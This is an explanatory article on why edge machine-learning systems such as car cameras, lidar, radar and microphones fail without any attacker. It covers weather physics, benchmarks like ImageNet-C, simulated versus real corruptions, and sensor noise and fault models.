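# Reliability of machine learning on edge devices when no one is attacking

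## Machine learning on edge devices and errors without an attacker

Edge machine learning runs machine learning models on devices at or near where data originates, such as phones, cameras, cars, wearables and factory sensors, instead of in a distant data centre. In normal use, fog, glare, electrical noise or ageing parts can cause these models to make wrong predictions even though nobody intends harm. Engineers classify such errors as reliability problems, separate from security problems, which involve attackers.

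A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, the type most common in cameras and cars, the parameters belong to layers of simple connected units. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of what can go wrong with such networks, describes how developers build one. During training, a computer runs examples with known answers through the network and adjusts the parameters over several rounds to bring the outputs closer to those answers. Developers then test the network on examples held back from training and install it in a product if it gets enough of them right. Running the trained model on a new input to get a prediction is called inference. Training needs a great deal of computation and typically takes place in the cloud, while inference for products like self-driving cars and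 health wearables typically takes place on the device. A good test score therefore covers only a finite set of examples collected beforehand, while the device in use processes other inputs.

An edge device is a device that runs a trained model at or near where the data is sensed. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes drones, industrial robots and smart home equipment as well as phones and cars. Its examples of hardware range from servers with two processors to a Google board that performs 4 trillion operations a second on 2 to 4 watts. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for the servers between users' equipment and the cloud, and calls a phone or a car an "end device".

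### Why inference runs on the device

Delay is the most obvious reason to run a model on an edge device. A car that sent each camera frame to a data centre would have to wait for a reply, and the wait would vary with the state of the network. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives autonomous driving as an example in which perception and planning must run on a scale of milliseconds. The same survey lists privacy, since voice recordings and medical text can stay where they originate, and the ability to work without a connection, for example in rural areas, underground trains and disaster zones. Running the model on the device also saves bandwidth, because a camera produces far more data than the short answer needed from it. Wang and colleagues cite a projection by the consultancy Gartner that about 75% of enterprise data would arise outside traditional data centres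 by 2025.

Belgoumri and colleagues argue that scarce resources and scattered data make faults in the data more frequent and more severe at the edge, and harder to detect and correct. Edge devices such as doorbell cameras can also be exposed to rain, while data centre computers run in a controlled building.

### From the scene to the action

Some cars use a forward camera to recognise speed-limit signs. The process starts with the scene, which includes the sign, the light falling on it and the air between it and the car. A sensor behind the lens converts the incoming light into electrical charge and then into numbers. Signal processing turns these numbers into a picture by correcting colour, suppressing noise and often compressing the result. The model computes a score for each type of sign from this picture. A processor carries out the model's arithmetic and holds its parameters in memory.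 The car then shows "30" to the driver or slows down.

Other devices have much the same chain of scene, sensor, signal processing, model, processor and action. In a smartwatch, the scene is a wrist and the sensor measures reflected light; in a factory, the scene is a bearing and the sensor measures vibration. Each stage works on the previous stage's output. The model receives only numbers, not the sign itself, so it can work exactly as its developers built it and still give the wrong answer because of something that happened three stages earlier.

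### Reliability and security

Shafique and colleagues treat robustness as a network's general ability to keep its integrity under varying conditions, and divide it into security and reliability. A network is secure if an attacker cannot steal information from it, tie up its resources, alter its parameters or mislead it with a crafted input. It is reliable if, with no explicit attacker present, environmental conditions during fabrication or use do not change its output, parameters or behaviour.

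For an error that comes from the environment they give a short condition:

f(x) ≠ f(x + EN)

Here f is the network, x is the input, and EN is environmental noise, meaning whatever the surroundings did to the input. If x is the picture of the sign on a clear day and x + EN is the picture of the same sign in fog, the condition holds when the network gives different answers for the two. EN can be any difference between the pictures, including one that depends on what is in them, and not only the random specks that the plus sign might suggest.

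The condition depends on a change in the output, regardless of whether the original output was right. A network that misread the sign as "80" in both clear air and fog would not meet it, and so would strictly count as reliable under the definition. For anyone who depends on the device, a more useful definition of reliability is giving correct outputs despite natural changes in conditions, inputs or hardware.

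Shafique and colleagues divide threats to reliability into two groups. The first is hardware faults, which may be transient, such as a bit in memory that flips once; intermittent, such as timing errors that come and go as a chip ages or heats up; or permanent, such as a circuit stuck at one value. The second, which they call neural network anomalies, begins with the input and can occur even when the electronics are working properly. Some of these anomalies come from the environment, as when fog or air pollution blurs the picture. Others come from data acquisition, or how the device captures the scene, where a change in brightness, contrast or camera angle can be enough to cause one. Shafique and colleagues trace both kinds to a failure to generalise to unseen inputs, which does the most damage when an input already lies close to the boundary between two answers.

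### Natural disturbances and attacks

The survey's formula for an attack looks almost the same. It adds a second term, δx, to the input and requires that δx stay small:

f(x) ≠ f(x + δx + EN), with δx ≤ ε

EN comes from the world and does not depend on the model, while an attacker uses knowledge of the model to compute δx, searching for the small change that does the most harm.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, express this as a difference between an average and a worst case. They start from accuracy, which for a classifier is the probability that its answer f(x) equals the correct label y, for inputs drawn from the same source as the training data:

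P(f(x) = y)

They then let c stand for a corruption, a degradation such as blur, snow or compression, and average the accuracy over corruptions according to how often each occurs:

E_c [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ]

For attacks the average gives way to a minimum, taken over every added change δ smaller than some budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sign-reading camera is right 95% of the time in clear weather, 90% in rain and 60% in dense fog, and that the weather is clear 80% of the time, rainy 15% and foggy 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 60, or 92.5%. An opponent who could choose the weather would always choose fog and reduce accuracy to 60%. A real attacker can often reduce it further by altering the input in ways tailored to the model.

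The average error rate depends on how often each type of corruption occurs, which is hard to know for a product that will be sold in many climates. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark weights its fifteen types of corruption equally in the final score. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often a given device will fail in the field.

Resistance to attacks and resistance to accidents overlap but are not the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks made a network's predictions considerably steadier under common disturbances, even though attackers had already learned to get around it.

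### Why accidents matter

Accidental errors can be as much of a concern as attacks, even though an attacker picks the worst case. An attack needs a person with a motive, some access and usually some knowledge of the model, while low light occurs every evening. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech recognition researchers have long given more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to malicious audio, because these ordinary disturbances are always present and remain unsolved. Devices can also process so much data that rare errors add up. A camera that analyses 30 frames a second processes about 2.6 million frames a day, so an error rate of one frame in 100,000 still produces about 26 errors a day. Most of them will do no harm, particularly if the device compares neighbouring frames before acting.

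Accidental errors can also affect many devices at once. If 1,000 cameras are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, about ten are wrong at any moment, which a small support team could handle. If they all fail only in the same weather, and that weather occurs 1% of the time, the long-run error rate is the same, but all 1,000 cameras fail together.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a version of this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company designs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a human agent for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, the answers came late, and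 waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo halted operations and resumed a day later. The outage overloaded the human support system because it affected many cars at once, and the account does not point to cars misreading the junctions.

Flooding exposed a more direct fault in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit and failed to come to a complete stop. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators put the share with the defect at 100%, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). On faster roads, the cars might detect standing water and slow down without stopping, which suggests that the error lay between the model's output and the action. Unlike a worn brake, a flaw in shared software affects every car that runs it, but a fix can be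 distributed just as quickly. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it had an interim update on all the affected vehicles by the day of the incident. That November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several robotaxis could not get through streets flooded by a storm and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

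### Covariate shift, random error and systematic error

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, p(x), while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y | x), stays the same. A developer who trains the sign reader on pictures from a sunny region and sells it on a foggy coast causes covariate shift, because the pictures differ but a sign that shows 30 still means 30. If the authorities gave an existing sign a new meaning, p(y | x) itself would change, which is often called concept shift. Covariate shift can occur even with a flawless camera, for example in a country where the trees and buildings look unlike those in the training set.

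The *International vocabulary of metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM, 2012), the reference for measurement terms, defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, and accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true one. Accuracy in this sense is not expressed as a number, unlike a classifier's accuracy, which is the percentage of its answers that are correct. A sensor can become less accurate without changing the score of the classifier that uses its readings, provided that the classifier tolerates the larger errors.

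JCGM splits measurement error into random error, which varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, and systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. Suppose a patch of the sign has a true brightness of 100 and four successive frames give 103, 96, 102 and 99, which average 100. If haze adds 20 to each reading, the frames give 123, 116, 122 and 119, and the average is 120. Averaging n readings with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so sixteen frames leave a quarter of it, but no number of frames reduces a constant offset like the haze. JCGM notes that a systematic error can be corrected when it is known, but a device in the field seldom has a reference value to compare its readings with.

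For the sign-reading camera, errors can enter along the chain as follows.

| Stage | Example | Random or systematic | Family in Shafique and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Fog lowers the contrast of the sign | Largely systematic while the fog lasts | Network anomaly, environment |
| Sensor | At dusk, the uneven arrival of light makes pixels fluctuate | Random | Network anomaly, data acquisition |
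| Signal processing | A software update sharpens every picture more than before | Systematic | Network anomaly, data acquisition |
| Model | The training pictures included no signs half covered in snow | Systematic: the same picture gives the same wrong answer | Network anomaly, failure to generalise |
| Processor | A particle flips a bit during a calculation | Random | Hardware fault, transient |
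| Processor | A memory cell is stuck at one value | Systematic | Hardware fault, permanent |
| Action | The car recognises "30" but its control rule brakes too late | Systematic | Neither |

The last row falls outside the survey's scheme, which covers the network and the hardware beneath it, although Waymo's recall seems to have involved a fault of this kind. A random fault can also act like a systematic one. A particle strikes memory at an unpredictable moment, but if it flips a bit in a stored parameter, the wrong value can stay there until the device corrects or reloads it, and until then every frame passes through the same faulty network.

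## Weather, light and dirt between the scene and the sensor

There may be fog, rain, snow or dust between a road sign and a car, and the cover in front of the sensor may be wet or dirty. The effect on a reading depends on the type of sensor. A camera records the light that the scene reflects from the sun, street lamps or headlights. A lidar emits short pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared, and calculates the distance to an object from the time the echo takes to return. A radar also uses echoes, but of radio waves. The wavelength of a typical 77 GHz car radar is about 4 millimetres, more than 4,000 times that of lidar light.

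### Fog in a camera picture

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, gives the brightness of each pixel as

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is a pixel's brightness in fog, and J is the brightness it would have in clear air. A, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. The distance to the object in metres is d, and the attenuation coefficient β is the thickness of the fog per metre. As d grows, t shrinks, and the fog's brightness gradually replaces the object's.

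Two neighbouring patches at the same distance have the same t and A, so I₁ − I₂ = t(J₁ − J₂), and t is also the fraction of the contrast that remains. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which used the model to add fog to street photographs, defines visibility as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05, so β is 2.996 divided by the visibility.

At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, so a speed-limit sign 50 metres away keeps a fraction t = exp(−0.03 × 50) ≈ 0.22 of its contrast. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the sign's digits have a brightness of 0.1, its background 0.9 and the fog 0.85. The camera records about 0.68 for the digits and 0.86 for the background, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.18. Software can restore the original contrast by amplifying it 4.5 times, but this amplifies the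 sensor's noise by the same factor.

Changing the colour of the light does not help much. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) examined over 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and found that the atmospheric light had nearly equal average amounts of red, green and blue. Fog looks grey because its droplets are large compared with the wavelengths of visible light and scatter all of them about equally.

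In the model, the fog is equally thick everywhere. Real fog often drifts in banks, and at night headlights light it unevenly, so neither β nor A is constant across a picture.

### Lidar and radar in fog, rain and snow

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, give the power of the echo from a solid object at distance R as

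P(fog) = exp(−2αR) · P(clear)

where α is the attenuation coefficient at the lidar's wavelength. In fog it is close to the camera's β: Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite measurements in which attenuation did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres. For the sign 50 metres away, the pulse therefore keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of the power it would have had in clear air. Echoes also weaken with the square of the distance in any weather, so distant objects drop out first.

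Fog reflects some of a lidar's pulse. If this echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in mid-air, closer than the object. Hahner and colleagues calculated an example in which the echo from thick fog was stronger than the echo from a solid object only 30 metres away. In real recordings, they found many false points in directions with open space and few where a hillside or other solid object at moderate range returned a strong echo. Some lidars can record the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. The last echoes contain fewer of these false points, but still a significant number.

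Bijelic and colleagues tested four car lidars in a French climate chamber that can hold fog at a chosen density. With visibility below 40 metres, the lidars could detect panels that reflect 90% of light only at well under 25 metres, too close for an emergency stop. The panels were damp, which may have made them easier to detect than dry ones. More laser power extended the range in fog, but in clear air or light fog it could overload the detector. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) simulated how such errors affect a detection model. As the fog thickened, the model missed more distant objects, and in the densest fog it also reported nonexistent cars and pedestrians near the vehicle.

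Fog barely weakens radar waves because its droplets, at around a hundredth of a millimetre, are tiny compared with the wavelength. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and scatter the waves more. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, gives the loss in heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour as about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77 GHz radar and about 35 for a 905-nanometre lidar. Each 10-decibel loss cuts the power to a tenth. Over the 200-metre round trip to an object 100 metres away, the rain leaves the radar echo with about 63% of its power and the lidar echo with 20%.

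Fog with 100 metres of visibility weakens a lidar signal by about 130 decibels per kilometre, far more than heavy rain does, because a given amount of water blocks more light as tiny droplets than as fewer large drops. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled both sensors over 200 metres and also found that fog weakened the lidar signal considerably, and more than rain did, but hardly affected the radar signal.

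Wet snow absorbs more of a radar's signal than dry snow. The 2021 survey estimates a loss of about 6 decibels per kilometre in snowfall of 10 millimetres an hour. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), a film of water on the radar's cover can bend the beam and spray from a wet road can produce false detections, but a layer of ice has no effect.

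The same physics applies to fixed sensors. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of systems that detect obstacles where roads cross railways, describes rain, fog, snow, hail, dust and sand as having broadly similar effects on radar. Each weakens the signal and scatters part of it back, by an amount that depends on the size, concentration and electrical properties of the particles.

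### Darkness, glare and dirt

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness barely affects them. A camera in the dark has to either collect light for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify a weak signal along with its noise. Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate pixels, which erases any detail brighter than their limit. Some of that light also scatters inside the lens and lowers the contrast of the surrounding area.

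Rain and snow also change the scene. Wet asphalt reflects lights, and settled snow covers lane markings and the edge of the road. These changes affect the camera's images even after the air has cleared.

Dirt or a raindrop on a camera lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch. The patch stays in the same part of the picture from frame to frame, which makes it a systematic error. Airborne dust is a particular problem for lidar. Bijelic and colleagues describe earlier field recordings in which laser sensors detected the dust cloud and missed the obstacles behind it. One of the lidars they tested was based on a design for combine harvesters, with a modified lens and a tinted cover that helped it cope with dust at close range but reduced its maximum range.

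*All Weather Perception* (2016) compared a vehicle's camera, lidar and radar in varying weather. The camera performed worst of the three in darkness and glare, but better than the lidar in rain and snow. The radar was the most robust in all weathers, but it often failed to detect pedestrians and gave less information about the shape and type of objects. The researchers considered cheap, reliable lens cleaning necessary for operation in any rain or snow. Fog impairs both camera and lidar, so adding a lidar to a camera helps more at night than in fog.

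### ImageNet-C and the measurement of lost accuracy

Physics gives the loss of signal, but the loss of accuracy also depends on the model. The benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, ImageNet-C, became the usual way to measure it for image classifiers. They took the test photographs of ImageNet, a collection for recognising everyday objects, and degraded them with software in fifteen ways:

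- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 degraded versions of the test set. Developers are supposed to train on other images, so that the test measures how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

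For each corruption c, the score adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as a yardstick:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the fifteen corruptions, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7, and its scores for fog and snow were 66 and 78. On clean pictures it was wrong 23.9% of the time against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so it had improved on AlexNet much more for clean pictures than for degraded ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's errors on clean pictures from its errors on degraded ones, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

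Large vision models have since cut these errors. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, where lower is better, for a model with about 7 billion parameters that learned from images without labels. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1. If the score is a ratio to AlexNet's error, the comparable figure for ResNet-50 is 76.7; if it is a plain error percentage, it is lower than ResNet-50's error on clean pictures. The improvement is large on either scale, but vast image collections probably include plenty of real fog and snow, so the test is likely to be closer to these models' training data than to ResNet-50's.

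Edge devices can rarely run a model of that size. The 7-billion-parameter version needs about 3,550 billion operations to process one small picture, while the smallest version of the same architecture has 21 million parameters and needs about 12 billion operations. The small version was trained using the large one but is less robust. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, it scored 50.9%, compared with 79.0% for the large version.

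### Object detection for driving

A driving system has to locate objects as well as name them. Researchers score object detectors by average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least a set amount, often 50%. Scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and the average over several types of object is called mean average precision (mAP).

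Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to three collections of photographs. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the average precision (AP) of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 to an average of 12.2 under corruption. On street scenes with fog simulated by Koschmieder's law, its AP fell to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at visibilities of roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres (β of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre).

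Real conditions lowered scores less in the same study. A detector trained on clear-weather pictures from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another, trained on daytime pictures, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Michaelis and colleagues warned that many pictures labeled "rainy" showed only wet roads.

Losses were larger in a newer test with harsher weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. The table gives each detector's mAP in clear weather and the share of that mAP lost in each condition.

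| Detector | Clear mAP | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The scores in the fog column are misleadingly high. Buses count for a quarter of the score, but the 490 fog pictures contain only 23 of them, and YOLOv8n happened to do better on those (0.66) than on buses in clear weather (0.54). All five detectors lost between 9% and 13% of their score for people in fog, and gains on buses helped to mask those losses in the overall score. The night column also has a small sample, with only 22 trucks, but scores at night fell for every type of object, including by 22% to 34% for cars and 35% to 49% for people.

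The comparison also mixes weather with geography. BDD100K comes from American roads and ACDC from European ones, so some of the loss may reflect unfamiliar streets, vehicles and cameras. But these differences also affect the fog, rain and snow scenes, so they cannot easily explain why night is so much worse.

The Seeing Through Fog dataset allows a cleaner comparison for lidar, because the same type of sensor recorded both clear and foggy scenes. Hahner and colleagues trained the detector PV-RCNN on the dataset's clear scenes. The detector's average precision for cars was 77 in clear weather, 70 in light fog and 46 in dense fog.

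Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, also become less reliable in bad weather and darkness. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested a driving model of this kind under simulated conditions. Its average collision rate rose from 0.29% with clean input to 0.45% in the heaviest fog, 0.48% in rain, 0.49% in snow and 0.54% in darkness. The increase came from planning further ahead. In the hardest darkness, the collision rate one second ahead stayed at 0.07%, while the rate three seconds ahead rose from 0.59% to 1.14%. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) tested existing vision-language models on data from real bad weather, using over 13,000 questions about synchronised camera, lidar and radar data, and found that they consistently did worse in such conditions.

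How much the old losses have shrunk therefore depends on the model. A detector built on the large DINOv3 model scored 65.6 on the standard COCO photographs and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same types of object under six kinds of changed conditions. The COCO-O score is an average, so it does not isolate the effect of weather. Small and medium detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes still lose about half their score at night. Cars and cameras will benefit from current progress on large models only if developers can compress those models enough to run on the device.

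### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

Many of these tests rely on simulation because real bad-weather data are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a set of real fog pictures, has only 101 images. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) rejects real bad-weather data as a benchmark partly because they come from different cities and vehicles than the large clear-weather training sets. A simulation can change only the weather in a picture, but simulated fog may not closely resemble real fog.

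Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* with segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or person. They took models trained on clear street scenes and scored each one on both the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity and real bad weather from ACDC. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76 overall, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.87 between simulated and real snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between the brightness corruption and real night.

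The two weak results have plausible causes. ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, whereas real fog hides far objects more than near ones. Its brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it simulates night poorly. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on simulated corruptions to compare models, and the overall correlation of 0.76 gives that some support. But this correlation accounts for only about 58% of the variation between models, and it concerns their ranking. A simulation could rank models correctly and still be far off on how often each one fails.

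In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues found that a change to the training data improved a detector's score several times more in simulated fog than in real snow or at night. They added copies of the training pictures repainted in the textures of artworks, to make the detector rely less on texture. Its score rose from 18.7 to 26.2 in the thickest simulated fog, but only from 23.6 to 24.2 in real snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night.

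More realistic simulated fog does not necessarily produce better detectors. Mohamed and Huang added fog to 270,000 clear pictures from Waymo's public dataset by estimating the distance of every pixel and applying Koschmieder's law. On simulated fog, detectors trained on the foggy pictures beat those trained on clear ones. On 1,140 pictures of real fog, the advantage disappeared. The model trained on clear pictures scored 0.065 mAP, and the two trained on simulated fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. All three scores are so low that the change of roads and cameras probably mattered as well. Training on real fog pictures from the same collection gave a score of 0.255 on held-out ones. In a separate comparison, 22 people judged the new fog more realistic than an older simulation 93% of the time, yet it was no more useful for training a detector.

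Lidar simulations have done somewhat better. When Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to the training data, all five of their detectors got better at detecting cars in real dense fog, by 1 to 5 points. Dense fog had lowered the same detectors' scores by 31 to 39 points, so most of the loss remained. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that simulated snow helped lidar detection most when combined with real snow scans. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving in graded fog, advises checking any result from it against real measurements.

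Simulation is thus a reasonable way to compare models and to study one disturbance at a time, though its results are more reliable for snow than for fog or night. A company that needs to know how often its cameras will miss a pedestrian in fog has to test them in real fog.

### Background noise in speech recognition

A voice assistant faces a similar problem with sound. Its microphone picks up background noise along with the speaker's voice, and engineers express the balance in decibels as the signal-to-noise ratio, 10·log₁₀(speech power / noise power). In open air, the power of a voice falls with the square of the distance. If a speaker moves from half a metre to two metres away, the microphone receives a sixteenth of the speech power, a loss of 12 decibels, while the noise from a fan or a busy street stays just as loud.

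Hendrycks and Dietterich list standardising input statistics among the methods that have made speech recognition more robust. The software subtracts the average of each sound feature over a recording and often divides by its spread, which can cancel a microphone's constant effect on the tone of the sound. It does little against a slammed door, or against other people talking, whose voices occupy the same frequencies as the speaker's.

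Speech researchers have a similar problem with simulation. They can easily produce test material by adding recorded noise to clean speech, but people in noisy places raise their voices and change how they pronounce words. Speech recorded in a quiet room lacks those changes.

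## Sensor noise, drift and failure

A sensor adds errors even when the air is clear and the room is quiet. Some come from the physics of sensing and affect even a new, flawless sensor, while others come from heat, wear or a broken part.

### Photon noise and read noise in a camera

Photons reach a camera at irregular intervals. Each photon that a pixel detects frees one electron, and the camera measures the accumulated charge at the end of the exposure. If a pixel detects N photons on average, the number in any one exposure follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √N. A pixel that averages 100 photons is typically off by about 10. This photon noise, or shot noise, comes from the light itself, so even a perfect sensor cannot avoid it, as *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) notes.

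The electronics add read noise when they measure the charge. Its standard deviation, r, is a number of electrons that does not depend on how bright the scene is. When two sources of noise are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variance is N for photon noise and r² for read noise, so the total standard deviation is √(N + r²), and the signal-to-noise ratio is

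SNR = N / √(N + r²)

A sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons gives these values:

| Photons detected (N) | Photon noise (√N) | Total noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.1 | 100 |

In very dim light, read noise dominates and the signal-to-noise ratio is close to N/r, where N is the photon count and r is the read noise, so halving the light halves the ratio. In bright light the ratio is close to √N, so halving the light lowers it by only about 30%. Under an industry standard for camera sensitivity, a ratio of 10 is acceptable and 40 is excellent. This sensor reaches those ratios at about 121 and 1,625 photons.

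Better electronics can reduce image noise only up to a point. *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) put the read noise of a high-end camera at more than 2 electrons. At 25 photons, eliminating a read noise of 2 electrons would raise the signal-to-noise ratio only from 4.6 to 5.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured how dim light affects a detector that finds people in unprocessed camera data. They took 500 brightly lit people from real photographs and simulated darker copies of each, with realistic photon and read noise. The detector's mean average precision fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons it found nobody. The real test photographs had not shown this decline because fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in them averaged under 100 electrons per pixel.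 The simulation left the camera's amplification unchanged, so some of the loss may come from the images being darker than those in training, rather than from noise.

Once photon noise has hidden a shape, a better classifier cannot recover it. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) simulated photon noise alone on small pictures of clothing. With a million detected photons the pictures looked identical to the originals, but with few enough even people could not tell what they showed. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) added simulated noise and blur to satellite pictures and found that moderate degradation did not necessarily reduce detection performance much. The strongest noise and blur together did more damage than either one alone.

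### Saturation, defective pixels and heat

A pixel can hold a limited number of electrons, and the circuit that converts their charge to a number has a maximum output, which is 16,383 in a 14-bit file. If a pixel is full at 30,000 electrons, a lamp that would free 40,000 and one that would free 90,000 produce the same reading, and no later processing can tell them apart.

A dead pixel gives the same low reading whatever the light, and a hot pixel reads too high. New sensors have very few of either. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) found 37 defective pixels in a sensor with about 46 million, and 24 of them were hot or cold. More defects appear as a sensor ages, and image processing can enlarge them. Cameras fill in each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours and then often compress the picture. According to *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), these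 two steps can spread the effect of two defects in the same 5 × 5 block of pixels across a 16 × 16 block. A fault in the readout electronics can do more harm, because it can blank or saturate a whole row or column, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) describes.

Heat frees electrons in silicon even in complete darkness. This dark current grows exponentially with temperature. A common rule of thumb is that it doubles with every 7 °C or so, in which case a camera at 60 °C behind a sunny windscreen collects about 32 times as many of these electrons as it does at 25 °C. If D is their average number per exposure, they add D to the variance:

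SNR = N / √(N + D + r²)

With 100 photons and a read noise of 5 electrons, adding 100 dark electrons lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 8.9 to 6.7. The camera can use a picture taken with no light to subtract the average dark signal, but the random variation in that signal remains. Cooling the sensor reduces the dark current but not the photon noise (*Notes on Images and Communication*, 2026). Long exposures can heat the sensor (*Towards Controllable Real Image Denoising with Camera Parameters*, 2025).

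Heat also makes hot pixels brighter. *On-Orbit Degradation of Solar Instruments* (2013) reports that hot pixels in one space instrument increased at a roughly steady rate, reaching 1.5% of the imaging area by April 2012. Radiation caused much of that damage, so a camera on the ground should age far more slowly.

### Common faults in other sensors

Motion, sound, gas and body sensors measure very different things but tend to fail in the same few ways. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier catalogues, one for aerospace sensors and one for wireless sensor networks, that list mostly the same faults. The table shows how the common faults would affect a thermometer in a room that warms by 1 °C between readings. The true temperature is x(t), the reading is y(t), and t counts the readings from 0.

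| Fault | Formula | Example readings (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | y(t) = x(t) | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 |
| Constant offset, or bias | y(t) = x(t) + b, with b = 3 | 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 |
| Wrong gain | y(t) = g·x(t), with g = 1.2 | 24, 25.2, 26.4, 27.6, 28.8, 30 |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + d·t, with d = 0.5 | 20, 21.5, 23, 24.5, 26, 27.5 |
| Stuck value | y(t) = c from some moment on, with c = 22 | 20, 21, 22, 22, 22, 22 |
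| Spike | y(t) = x(t) + m at one moment, with m = 40 | 20, 21, 22, 63, 24, 25 |
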